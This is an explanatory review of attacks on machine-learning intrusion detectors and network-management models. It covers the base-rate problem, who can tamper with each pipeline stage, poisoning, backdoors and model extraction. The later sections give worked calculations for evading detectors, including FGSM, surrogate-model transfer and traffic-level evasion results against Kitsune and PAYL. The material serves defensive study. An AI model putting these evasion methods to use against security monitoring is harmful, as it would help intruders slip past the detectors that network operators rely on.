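# Security risks of machine-learning components in network management and intrusion detection

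## What do learned models do in a network, and where can an attacker reach them?

Computer networks carry more traffic than staff could read, so organisations leave most of the monitoring to software. An intrusion detection system (IDS) monitors network traffic or individual machines and raises an alert when it detects signs of an attack. If it sits in the path of the traffic, it can also block traffic. Network management software tracks the health of routers, links and radio cells, finds the causes of faults and changes settings to keep the service running. For a long time, both were mainly rule-based, with people writing the conditions for each decision. Many now contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it by hand.

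Learning creates its own security problem because the data a component learns from and the data it judges come largely from the network, where some of the people sending traffic are the ones it is meant to catch. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, used an IDS as their running example and asked whether a malicious party could make it malfunction by sending it certain events. The answer depends on what the models do at each step and which steps an outsider, an employee or a supplier can affect.

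### From packets to a verdict

A network sensor receives packets, the small blocks into which computers divide the data they send. Many learned detectors work on summaries of these packets. Software groups the packets of one exchange between two network addresses into a flow, which records quantities such as duration, packet count and byte count. Each quantity that a model takes as input is a feature. The model therefore classifies a file download or a run of password guesses from a short row of numbers, and two exchanges with the same row get the same result whatever they carried. This gives an attacker less to disguise than the full traffic, although altering the numbers directly (a feature-space attack) is much easier than altering real traffic that must still do its harm (a problem-space attack).

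The simplest way for an IDS to detect an attack is to match traffic against signatures, which are patterns of bad traffic written in advance. A good signature is very specific, so it causes few false alarms. But the signature for a new exploit (an input that takes advantage of a software flaw) arrives late, because a researcher first has to capture and analyze the exploit, then write, test and ship a rule. This can take days or weeks, according to Stack Overflow's *When the sensor starts thinking* (2026).

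A classifier learns from examples instead of following a written pattern. People label past traffic as normal or as an attack, and a training algorithm searches for the function that reproduces those labels with the least error. Barreno and colleagues write this function as f(x), which returns either "normal" or "intrusion" for each network event x. Researchers often assume that future traffic will follow the same distribution as the training set, which statisticians call stationarity. This assumption constantly fails in working networks because new applications appear, users change their habits and attackers change their tools. This concept drift leaves a trained model outdated. In *Kitsune*, Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) object to training on labelled traffic because labelling takes time and money, normal traffic differs from one network to the next, and nobody can collect every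 kind of attack for a training set.

Anomaly detection software learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. It needs no examples of attacks, and in principle it can catch ones that nobody has seen before. Kitsune, a research prototype designed for cheap routers, does this with a neural network and without any labels.

Its building block is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to output a copy of its own input. Copying would be trivial if every number could pass straight through, so designers commonly make the middle layer narrower than the input. The network then has to squeeze each row of features into fewer numbers and rebuild the row from those. It can do this well only by picking up regularities in its training data, for instance that flows with many packets usually carry many bytes. A row that follows the regularities comes back nearly intact. One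 that breaks them comes back distorted, and the size of the distortion serves as the anomaly score. Mirsky and colleagues measure it as the root mean squared error between the n input features x and their rebuilt values y:

RMSE = √( [(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²] / n )

Suppose that a flow has three features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with the values 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10, and that the autoencoder returns 0.25, 0.35 and 0.10. The error is about 0.04. For another flow, with the values 0.90, 0.10 and 0.80, the autoencoder returns 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, an error of about 0.42. The basic scheme in the Kitsune paper sets the alert threshold by multiplying φ, the largest error that occurred during training on clean traffic, by a sensitivity factor β of at least 1. If φ is 0.10 and β is 1.5, the threshold is 0.15, so the first flow passes and the second raises an alert.

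That scheme depends on the training traffic being clean. A single unusual flow during training, whether benign or planted, can set φ by itself, and every later attack can then score higher without triggering an alarm.

Kitsune divides the features among many small autoencoders and feeds their errors into a final one, which combines them like a vote. During training it learns from each instance once and then discards it, so it doesn't have to store traffic. Mirsky and colleagues tested it on a working network of surveillance cameras and on a network of connected devices, and measured its speed on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They report that it detected anomalies about as well as detectors that can store their data and revisit it.

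### Why most alerts are false

A detector that performs well in tests can still raise far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose a network carries one million flows a day, 10 of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On average, the detector raises 9.9 true alerts a day (10 × 0.99) and about 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001), so only about 1% of its alerts are for real attacks.

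Psychologists and statisticians call the neglect of this effect the base-rate fallacy. In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked it out for IDSs with Bayes' theorem. Let I stand for an intrusion and A for an alert. The probability that an alert is real is then

P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [ P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I) ]

Here P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) the false-alarm rate. Since intrusions are rare, P(I) is tiny and P(not I) is almost 1, so the result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alerts are real. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, the share falls to 58%. With perfect detection but a false-alarm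 rate of 1 in 1,000, it falls to about 2%. For half of the alerts in the million-flow network above to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

How many false alarms people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson set his limit at half of all alarms being false. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and ships, which suggest that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by that point. He then compared published test results with his requirement. The anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high, while the best signature-based system came close in a test that used simulated traffic. Those detectors are long obsolete, but the arithmetic applies to any detector that looks for rare events.

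The rarity of attacks also makes accuracy a misleading measure. In the million-flow network, a detector that never raises an alert classifies 99.999% of flows correctly, while the detector that catches nearly every attack classifies about 99.9% correctly. A reported accuracy of 99% means little to an operator who doesn't also know the false-alarm rate and the proportion of attacks in the test data.

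An attacker who cannot evade a detector may instead be able to get it switched off. Barreno and colleagues describe attacks that cause so many errors, including false alarms on legitimate connections, that administrators disable the IDS. A team that already receives 1,000 false alerts a day may do this after relatively few more.

### The loop that manages the network

Network management follows a similar path and adds a step at the end. Software collects telemetry (the logs, metrics and request traces that a system records about itself) and uses it to estimate what is wrong or soon will be. It then selects a change and applies it. New telemetry shows the effect, and the cycle begins again. Learned models can be used for monitoring, diagnosis, configuration or control, which are all parts of this cycle. One model may flag a failing link, another may pick the most likely cause out of a hundred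 simultaneous alarms, and a third may forecast the next day's load so that the network can set capacity in advance. In IT departments, using machine learning to detect, diagnose and repair faults is called AIOps.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that becomes slow after a routine software release. An automated assistant looks up what changed and who owns it, runs a few queries on logs and metrics to distinguish between possible causes, and proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. In the paper's design, the remedy must then pass policy checks and be applied to a small part of the system first, with triggers that reverse it if things get worse.

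Mobile networks use different input data, but the loop is the same. *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks* (2025) proposes a research design, not a deployed system, that starts with readings from base stations: how much radio capacity is in use, how strong and clean the signals are, and how many users have connected. These readings feed models that are retrained as conditions change, and a validation stage compares each new model with the existing one before approving it. The output is a candidate policy, such as moving some users to another cell or changing the order in which the station serves them.

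When an IDS only raises alerts, a person can catch a wrong verdict before it takes effect. A control loop may act without that check. Its output changes how traffic moves, so the next round of telemetry reflects the previous decision. A false reading at the start of the loop can therefore affect later decisions as well as the first.

### What runs in working networks

Ordinary commercial equipment now uses learned detection in a supporting role. In March 2024 Snort (2024), an open-source intrusion prevention project, released SnortML, a learned detection engine that Cisco offers in its firewalls. SnortML uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the text a browser sends with a web request contains an exploit, rather than working from flow summaries. According to the Snort rule-writing guide, the engine can generate an alert based on that probability, and the user can configure the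 alert to block the traffic. The classifiers run in parallel with the signature engines, as Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* explains, so they supplement the rules rather than replace them. Axelsson notes that researchers had proposed combining signatures with anomaly detection as early as 1988.

The first model covered SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a web form. Cisco later added command injection, which does the same with operating-system commands, and announced in September 2025 that SnortML also covered cross-site scripting, which places malicious code in web pages. Cisco's *SnortML* documentation lists the original rule as on by default only in the Maximum Detection policy; under other policies, an administrator has to enable blocking. SnortML can't inspect encrypted web requests unless the firewall decrypts them first.

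Evidence of how well SnortML performs in the field comes mostly from its maker, Cisco. Cisco claims that SnortML can catch new variants of known types of flaw without a new signature, but cautions that it may not detect every instance of an attack type it supports. Cisco also ran it on the network of the Black Hat USA 2025 security conference and reports that it added a layer of detection to the ordinary rules. Training classes on that network send out attack traffic all day, so the base rate of attacks is far higher than in an office, which makes any detector look better.

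*6G* (2026), an article on the next generation of mobile networks, describes current network management as a mixture of automated functions, manual configuration, trouble tickets and human incident response, with autonomy that varies by operator, part of the network and task. Much of the existing automation follows rules, with self-organising radio networks and rule-based closed loops already handling recurring decisions.

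Industry bodies have published scales of network autonomy for different purposes. NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, uses its levels to describe a target way of working, while TM Forum, a telecommunications industry association, supplies a method for grading particular scenarios. Neither scale counts the networks at each level, and a claim that a network has reached "Level 4" may hold for only one task in one part of that network. *Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026) gives NGMN's Level 4, fully autonomous closed-loop control, as the target. At that level, human operators set objectives and exception thresholds but no longer approve individual decisions. The article also cites an industry research report's claim that agents built on language models can create, configure, optimise and repair network slices, which are virtual networks that share the same equipment. That claim concerns capability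 and does not establish that operators have handed over these tasks.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that safeguards for such a handover are incomplete. Sharma (2026), of the equipment maker Ericsson, writes in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* that no standardised mechanism exists to intercept a model's individual outputs and check them before they change a live network. Sharma has an interest in this claim because the paper proposes such a mechanism, but the survey by Bilal and colleagues is consistent with it. They reviewed 185 records, with searches up to late August 2026, and found comparatively strong evidence for language-model systems that retrieve information and help with diagnosis. The evidence becomes much less complete as systems come closer to changing configurations or running a closed loop.

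Bilal and colleagues describe autonomy as a ladder and define each rung by what a system may read, what it may write and which checks it cannot bypass. On the lowest rung, an assistant gathers and summarises information. On higher rungs it suggests queries and repairs, then drafts configuration changes, and at the top it submits changes continuously and verifies the results. This description is more useful for a security assessment than a general label such as "AI-driven" because it shows whether an attacker could corrupt only advice, which an engineer might notice, or also commands, which only automatic checks could stop.

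### Who can write to each stage

An attacker needs some way to get data, code or settings into the pipeline. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard reference for these routes. It covers both generative systems and predictive ones, which classify or forecast. NIST judges that predictive systems still make up most industrial uses of AI, and it lists six capabilities an attacker may have against them. The attacker may control the training data, the labels on that data, the model itself, the source code or the data the model receives after deployment, or may be able to send queries and see the answers. In a network, different people have these capabilities at different stages.

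| Stage | Who can write there | What a hostile writer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Captured traffic | Anyone able to send packets to or through the network | Shape the input that the model judges |
| Telemetry | Users and devices whose activity it records; intruders on a monitored machine | Give a false picture of load or faults |
| Training data and labels | Outsiders, if the system learns from live traffic; analysts; data suppliers | Shift what the model treats as normal |
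| Feature-extraction code and libraries | Vendors, open-source maintainers, the operator's own developers | Distort the numbers before any model receives them |
| Model files and updates | Vendors; staff who install models; intruders at either | Swap the model or plant a flaw in it |
| Thresholds, policies and configuration files | Administrators; intruders with their credentials | Silence alerts or widen what a controller may do |

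Outsiders have the widest access to the entries at the top of this table. An IDS can't avoid giving them that access, because a sensor on an internet connection has to accept whatever arrives, whereas a bank can decide who may submit documents to its internal systems. NIST classifies the ability to alter inputs after deployment as "testing data control", and in a network almost anyone has it.

Whether outsiders can also reach the training data depends on how the detector is trained. Some detectors train once, on a dataset that their makers have collected and inspected, while others keep learning from live traffic to follow concept drift. Anyone who sends packets to the second kind also supplies part of its training data. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that continuous learning makes a system more flexible but gives an adversary the opportunity to shape each change, and that a gradual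 attack may be hard to detect.

Suppliers can also alter a model before customers receive it. Cisco's research group, Talos, trains the SnortML models and delivers them through regular updates. Customers therefore don't have to collect attack data, and outsiders on their networks are kept away from the training process. But a corrupted update could reach many networks at once, which has long been a concern with signature updates too. A flaw in a neural network is harder to inspect than a bad signature, because it lies in thousands of numerical weights rather than in a line that an engineer can read. NIST classifies malicious changes by suppliers of model technology as a form of poisoning.

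An insider may not have to touch the model. In the autoencoder example, an administrator who raised the sensitivity factor from 1.5 to 5 would raise the alarm threshold from 0.15 to 0.50, and the odd flow, with its error of 0.42, would pass. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity and concentrates on those that exploit the statistical nature of learning. Defenders have to worry about both, because an intruder with administrator credentials will usually take the easier option of changing a setting.

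### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

Barreno and colleagues use "attack" for an assault on the learning system and "intrusion" for an assault on the computers behind it, which is useful when one event can be either or both. They classify attacks by how the attacker exerts influence, how specific the aim is, and what kind of damage results. A causative attack alters the training process through the training data, while an exploratory attack looks for mistakes the model already makes, without affecting training. A targeted attack has a specific aim, such as getting one particular exploit past the intrusion detection system, while an indiscriminate attack can use any exploit. An attack damages integrity if intrusions pass as normal, and availability if errors of all kinds become so frequent that the system is unusable.

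NIST's taxonomy, whose terms are now standard, keeps integrity and availability as categories of attack, adds privacy, and also sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment.

Evasion means changing an input at decision time so that a trained model misjudges it. In image research, the altered picture usually has to look unchanged to a person. Altered network traffic doesn't have to meet this requirement because people don't view flows as they view pictures, but it still has to obey the network's rules and carry out the intrusion.

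Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data or parameters so that it later makes wrong decisions. One variant, clean-label poisoning, assumes that the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. An outsider on a network is usually in this position, since they can send any traffic but cannot control how the defender's analysts or tools label it. NIST notes that poisoning of model parameters is most common in federated learning, where several participants train a model jointly by sending updates to a central server. This would include network operators who train a shared model without sharing their traffic data.

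A backdoor is a flaw planted in training that makes a model err only when a chosen pattern appears. The model behaves normally on clean test data, so a routine accuracy test may not expose the backdoor. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training data and later inputs, although access to the source code can serve instead. If a detector learns continuously from live traffic, a patient outsider could in principle meet both requirements by sending packets.

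Model extraction means querying a model to learn about its structure or parameters. NIST lists it as a privacy attack because it exposes proprietary information. Against an IDS, extraction is more often preparation for evasion than an end in itself. An attacker who has a good imitation of the detector, called a surrogate model, can test traffic on it privately and send only the traffic that evades it. Inputs that evade one model often evade another, so an imperfect surrogate can be good enough.

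These ideas originated in network security. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to attacks on spam filters, a decade before the 2014 work on image recognition that is commonly believed to have started it. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when they targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. That software was a hybrid in which a learned component produced rules.

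The danger of these attacks depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real intruders know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and observe the answers. NIST considers this the most practical setting. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. NIST singles out knowledge of the features as important in cybersecurity, where software usually extracts features before training. For example, an intruder who knows that a detector counts packets and bytes can try to disguise those counts.

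Secrecy offers only partial protection. Barreno and colleagues advise defenders to assume that attackers know the learning algorithm, and think the choice of features can realistically be kept secret only in systems with few deployments. They also point out that a detector shared by many organisations can adapt quickly to new intrusions, but anyone with a copy can test against it until something gets through. A detector trained separately on each network is harder to study but has less data to learn from.

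Feedback matters as much as prior knowledge. If a system refuses forbidden requests, an attacker can map what it accepts by trying one input after another. This may take a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space if the attacker does not know what kind of boundary the model draws, or only a few well-chosen probes if the attacker knows the learning algorithm. An IDS that only logs alerts gives outsiders no such feedback. Once the operator lets it block traffic automatically, every dropped connection gives outsiders feedback, which amounts to a form of query access they did not have before.

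## How can malicious traffic be changed so that a learned detector passes it?

A learned detector classifies traffic from a row of numbers, so an attacker can calculate how to evade it. The attacker usually looks for the smallest change to a malicious input that makes the model return "normal". Small changes are preferable because each change has a drawback for the attacker, such as lower speed or extra packets, and because a heavily altered attack may no longer work.

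### The smallest change that flips the verdict

Let x be the features of a malicious flow, f the detector and δ the change that the attacker makes. The problem is then to

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f(x + δ) = normal and x + δ ∈ Ω

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and Ω is the set of feature values that the attacker can produce. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that is easier to solve computationally. It minimises the sum of the size of the change and a loss that measures how far the model's output is from the verdict the attacker wants, while keeping every feature between 0 and 1. Studies differ widely in how strictly they define Ω, and that choice largely determines whether a result applies to real traffic.

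The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014 for image classifiers, gives a quick approximate answer:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

L is the model's loss for the correct answer, here "attack", so a higher L means that the model is more wrong. The gradient ∇L contains one number per feature, which shows how fast L rises as that feature increases. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every feature moves by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises L. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas training uses gradients to adjust them and reduce the loss.

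Take an invented detector with three standardised features, for which 0 is the average of normal traffic and 1 is one standard deviation above it:

Score = 0.8 · (packet rate) − 0.5 · (gap between packets) + 0.6 · (bytes returned)

The detector raises an alarm if the score is above 1.0. An attack flow with the values 1.5, −0.4 and 0.5 scores 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.7, so the attacker has to lower the score by 0.7. Sending more slowly, widening the gaps and drawing fewer bytes from the victim each lower it. Changing each feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6) · ε = 1.9ε, so the attacker needs an ε of about 0.7 / 1.9 ≈ 0.37. The new flow, with the values 1.13, −0.03 and 0.13, scores just under 1.0 and passes.

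Which change is smallest depends on how the attacker measures size. FGSM limits the largest change to any one feature. An attacker who wants to alter only one feature could lower the packet rate, but would have to lower it by 0.88.

The change required in each feature shrinks as the number of features grows. Kumar and colleagues used 77 features from one of their datasets. If a detector like the one above had that many, with an average weight of 0.6, moving each feature by 0.015 in the right direction would lower the score by the same 0.7. This helps explain why models with many inputs do so badly in experiments where the attacker can alter every input freely.

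In this example the weights are fixed, so one step is enough. A neural network's gradient changes with the input, so a direction that is right at the start may be wrong further along. Iterative methods such as projected gradient descent therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. If a feature leaves the permitted range, they move it back to the edge. They usually find better solutions than FGSM, but take longer.

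### Attacking a model from outside

The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate these gradients. An attacker without them can calculate the gradients on a surrogate model instead. If the altered flow also evades the real detector, researchers say the attack transfers.

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient for each feature, which may explain why transfer often works. Suppose that the attacker's surrogate has learned the weights 0.6, −0.6 and 0.5, with the same alarm threshold of 1.0. None of the weights is right, but all the signs are, so the surrogate gives the attacker the correct direction for every feature. However, it underestimates how far the features must move. The surrogate scores the original attack flow at 1.39, and a step of 0.23 is enough to evade it. On the real detector, the same step only lowers the score from 1.7 to 1.26, which still raises an alarm. If the attacker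 doubles the step to 0.46, the real score falls to 0.83 and the flow passes. An attacker with an imperfect surrogate can therefore compensate by changing the traffic more than the surrogate requires.

Some attackers can train the surrogate on the target's classifications. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* describes IDSGAN, a 2018 attack that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network generates altered flow features, and the other, the surrogate, learns from the target's classifications. The researchers tested the altered features on seven kinds of classifier. The method works only if the attacker can see the target's classifications.

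Other attackers prepare without contacting the target. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who wants to evade a detector on an Internet of Things (IoT) network, which connects devices such as sensors and household appliances. The attacker gathers public information about the network, builds a similar one from devices on the market, records its traffic and trains a surrogate on the recordings. The attacker must also guess which features the detector uses. It helps that many detectors use duration, packet counts and byte counts, which widely available software calculates.

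Debicha and colleagues' attack, Distance to Target Center, doesn't use gradients. It moves the features of a malicious flow towards the average of normal traffic in growing steps, and stops when the surrogate classifies the flow as normal. The attacker needs the surrogate only to decide when to stop, and doesn't need to know the weights. In the three-feature example, normal traffic averages 0 on every feature, and moving all three features 42% of the way there lowers the score from 1.7 to 0.99. Debicha and colleagues caution that transfer isn't guaranteed and may be only partial for some attacks.

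### Why traffic is harder to alter than images

The features of a network flow are measurements of what two machines did, so an attacker can change them only by changing the behaviour of at least one machine. This is more constrained than altering an image, where software can write slightly different pixel values straight into a file and the result is still an image.

Network traffic must follow protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data. Slightly changing a protocol or port number, as FGSM would change a pixel, may point to a different service or none at all. Packet counts must also be whole numbers. A feature row that breaks such rules might get past the model, but no network could carry the traffic it describes.

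The victim also determines some of the features. In the worked example, the attacker can't directly choose how many bytes the victim's server returns. With that feature fixed at 0.5, the attacker can change only packet rate and gap, and a step of ε lowers the score by 1.3ε instead of 1.9ε. The attacker now has to move both by 0.54, to 0.96 and 0.14, and the attack runs slower.

Even this answer may be impossible, because packet rate and gap are closely related. Suppose normal flows average 100 packets a second (standard deviation 40), with gaps averaging 12.25 milliseconds (standard deviation 15). The original attack sends 160 packets a second, 6.25 milliseconds apart, which is consistent. The altered values correspond to about 138 packets a second and gaps of about 14.4 milliseconds. But packets 14.4 milliseconds apart arrive at only about 70 a second, so no real flow can have both values.

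The attacker can adjust only the sending speed, and slowing down changes both features at once. At 127 packets a second, the gap is about 7.9 milliseconds, the score is 0.99 and the flow passes. Sending 10,000 packets then takes 79 seconds instead of 63. Evasion is still possible here, but the calculation on the features alone gave the wrong speed.

Debicha and colleagues handle these links by sorting 13 features into three groups. Their attacker can directly change the flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes it sends. Five others follow from these, such as the total number of packets and the packet rate. The remaining five stay fixed: the packets and bytes that the victim sends back, the protocol and the two port numbers.

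Kumar and colleagues instead use a statistical method to find features that an attacker can alter. They calculate how strongly each pair of features is correlated in the data, group the features that vary together, and alter only the relatively independent ones. This leaves 16 to 30 features to alter, depending on the dataset, and no expert has to choose them by hand. But correlation doesn't show who controls a feature. For example, one of the independent features they name is the size of the smallest backward packet, which is sent by the machine that answers. They also acknowledge that changing the smallest forward packet can affect the average packet size.

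Finally, the altered traffic must still carry out the attack. An attacker guessing passwords can wait longer between guesses and still find the right one, but a flood works by overwhelming the victim with traffic, so slowing it down weakens it. Adding to the traffic is generally safer than removing from it, because the attacker can add a delay or a packet that the victim ignores, while a removed packet may be one the attack needs.

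### From feature values back to packets

An attacker who has found a feature row that evades the model still has to produce traffic with those features. Researchers call this the inverse feature mapping problem. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023), which deals with models that compare computer programs, explains that the step from objects to features often can't be reversed. In networks, many different exchanges produce the same feature row, and some rows, such as the one with 138 packets a second and gaps of 14.4 milliseconds, match no exchange. The step is also not differentiable, so the attacker can't extend the gradient calculation from the features back to the packets to find out which packet to alter.

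Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general account of problem-space attacks. They call the changes that an attacker didn't want but can't avoid "side-effect features". If x is the original row, δ the intended change and η the side effects, then the altered object has the features

x + δ + η

For example, an attacker who slows a flow to lower its packet rate also makes it last longer. If the detector uses duration as a feature, that increase is part of η and may raise or lower the score. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that in settings like this the attacker generally can't calculate the exact effect of η in advance.

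They also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists, so if no permitted feature row evades the model, no real traffic does either. The reverse doesn't hold, because a row that evades the model may have no matching traffic. A successful feature-space experiment therefore shows only a possible weakness. A failed search doesn't rule out an attack, because the search method may have been poor.

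An attack can still succeed when the actual features differ from the intended ones. *PAD* (2023), a paper on malware detection, describes earlier attacks that translated an altered feature row back into a file only approximately. The features extracted from the new files differed from the intended ones, yet the files still evaded anti-malware scanners. The attacker only needs the features to fall on the normal side of the detector's boundary, not at an exact point. This evidence comes from files, though, and network traffic differs because it also includes the victim's replies.

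Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, avoid the inversion by searching among versions of the traffic itself. Their attacker solves

minimise C′(E′(t̂)) + λ · D(t̂, t), subject to t̂ ∈ M(t)

Here t is the original malicious traffic and t̂ is an altered version. E′ is the attacker's copy or imitation of the software that extracts the features, and C′ is a surrogate model that scores how malicious those features look. D measures how much the attacker has changed the traffic, λ sets how heavily that change is penalized, and M(t) is the set of versions of t that still do the intended harm.

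One attack changes malicious traffic in two steps. First, a GAN generates sets of feature values that a surrogate model of the detector accepts as normal but that are as close as possible to those of the malicious traffic. These sets serve only as targets, so they need not match any real traffic. A search program then creates altered versions of the malicious traffic, extracts their features and measures how close each version comes to the targets. In each round, it moves the other versions towards the best ones found so far. The program can change the timing of packets and add harmless ones, but it never deletes or reorders the original packets.

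### Experiments that built real traffic

Attackers could calculate how to evade anomaly detectors before deep learning was in use. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) tested a polymorphic blending attack on PAYL, a research detector that learns how often each byte value appears in normal packets. Malicious code tends to contain unusual byte values, so the attacker encodes it to consist mostly of common ones, then pads the packet with ordinary data until its byte frequencies resemble the normal profile.

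The dataset contained 4.7 million packets from 15 days of web traffic, and PAYL trained on the first 14 days. The attacker knew PAYL's features and algorithm but had to estimate its trained profile from part of the last day's traffic. Fogla and Lee proved that finding the best encoding is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This difficulty gave PAYL little protection, because a standard optimisation program took 6.5 seconds on average to find a solution within 0.2% of the best.

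Fogla and Lee built complete attack packets and reported their anomaly scores rather than a success rate. They set the alarm threshold so that PAYL would wrongly flag 1% of normal traffic. With the more effective of their two encodings, an attack spread over two packets scored below the threshold when the packets were 730 or 1,460 bytes long. With 418-byte packets, the attack needed eight packets. Evading a stricter version of PAYL, which counts pairs of neighbouring bytes, took at least three packets of 730 bytes.

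That threshold already favored the defender because it allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would overwhelm the operator of a real network, as the base-rate calculation in the previous section shows. An operator would normally raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, and Fogla and Lee point out that more blended attacks would then pass.

Han and colleagues attacked Kitsune, the autoencoder-based detector from the previous section. They used three kinds of malicious traffic from Kitsune's own dataset and three from CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset recorded on a large test network. Their attacker had no access to the model or its output, but could collect normal traffic on a network they controlled. The attacker knew all of Kitsune's features in one version of the attack and none in another. The attacker could add up to one packet for every two original ones and take up to five times as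 long as the original traffic.

The table gives the evasion rate, which is the share of malicious traffic that Kitsune detected before the changes but missed afterwards.

| Malicious traffic | Dataset | All features known | No features known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet scanning for devices | Kitsune | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input to find flaws) | Kitsune | 98.7% | 82.7% |
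| SSDP flood (denial of service) | Kitsune | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Port scan | CIC-IDS2017 | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| Password guessing | CIC-IDS2017 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | CIC-IDS2017 | 55.9% | 33.1% |

Knowledge of the features mattered most for the port scan, where the evasion rate fell by about 62 percentage points without it. The DDoS attack was hard to hide because its original anomaly scores were many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other attacks. The changes cut these scores by more than 99.9%, but nearly half of the traffic that Kitsune had detected still scored above the threshold.

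Because Kitsune scores each packet separately, a defender can still notice an attack at these evasion rates. In the Mirai test, Kitsune originally detected about 7,400 malicious packets. At an evasion rate of 83.5%, about 1,200 of them would still raise an alarm, and at 99.4% about 40 would. An operator might need only one alert to notice the intrusion, provided that it didn't get lost among false ones.

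The evasion rate also depended heavily on the detector being attacked. For the Mirai traffic, it fell from 99% to 39% when Han and colleagues gave Kitsune's autoencoders flow summaries instead of packet-level statistics. It was 34% when they kept the packet-level features but used an isolation forest, a simpler method that flags points that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest. In both cases the attacker knew which features the detector used.

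Han and colleagues' attack also outperformed an earlier white-box attack on traffic in every comparison they made across models and feature sets. The two attacks used different search methods, so this doesn't mean that knowing less helps an attacker. A better search with full knowledge might have beaten both.

Han and colleagues then replayed the original and altered traffic on simulated networks to check that the attacks still worked. For example, the original Mirai scan had found eight open devices, so they checked whether the altered scan found them too. All six kinds of traffic still had the same final result, although the floods used less bandwidth because of the longer gaps. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises existing problem-space attacks on network detectors for not testing whether the altered traffic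 remains malicious. Han and colleagues did test this, but with recordings they had altered in advance, not a live attack that adapts to the victim's replies.

### Experiments that altered only feature vectors

Most of the earlier experiments that Han and colleagues review changed the feature values given to the detector, without altering any packets. For example, the 2020 survey lists a 2019 white-box attack on Kitsune that used FGSM and three other methods, and Han and colleagues classify it as a feature-space attack. Such experiments are easier to run because the researcher can simply edit the values in a public dataset. Two studies from 2026 look more closely at which features an attacker could plausibly change, but neither reports sending altered packets over a network.

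NetDiffuser is designed to evade both the intrusion detector and a filter that looks for manipulated inputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that FGSM and similar methods produce flows that don't resemble real traffic, so a filter can detect them. They therefore use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in steps. After each step, NetDiffuser changes the relatively independent features to mislead the detector. The next step makes the flow look more like real traffic again.

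Kumar and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the detectors, four neural networks, and tested them on three public datasets, CICIDS2017, CICDDoS2019 and UNSW-NB15. They measured success as the relative fall in a detector's accuracy after the filter had removed the inputs it flagged as manipulated. NetDiffuser's success rate ranged from 8% to 50%, and its largest gain over the corresponding standard attack was about 30 percentage points. These figures don't show what share of malicious flows got through, because accuracy also falls when normal flows raise alarms, which the attacker in the paper's threat model may also want.

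NetDiffuser's advantage depends mostly on the filter. For the simplest of the four networks, tested on UNSW-NB15, plain FGSM reduced accuracy from 89% to 16%, while the NetDiffuser version reduced it only to 66%. With the filter in place, the NetDiffuser version did more damage, reducing accuracy to 47% compared with 62% for plain FGSM. FGSM's step size of 0.3 let it move a feature by nearly a third of its 0-to-1 range, which may partly explain why the filter caught so much of it. Against a detector without such a filter, an attacker would usually do more damage with plain FGSM, which is older and much faster.

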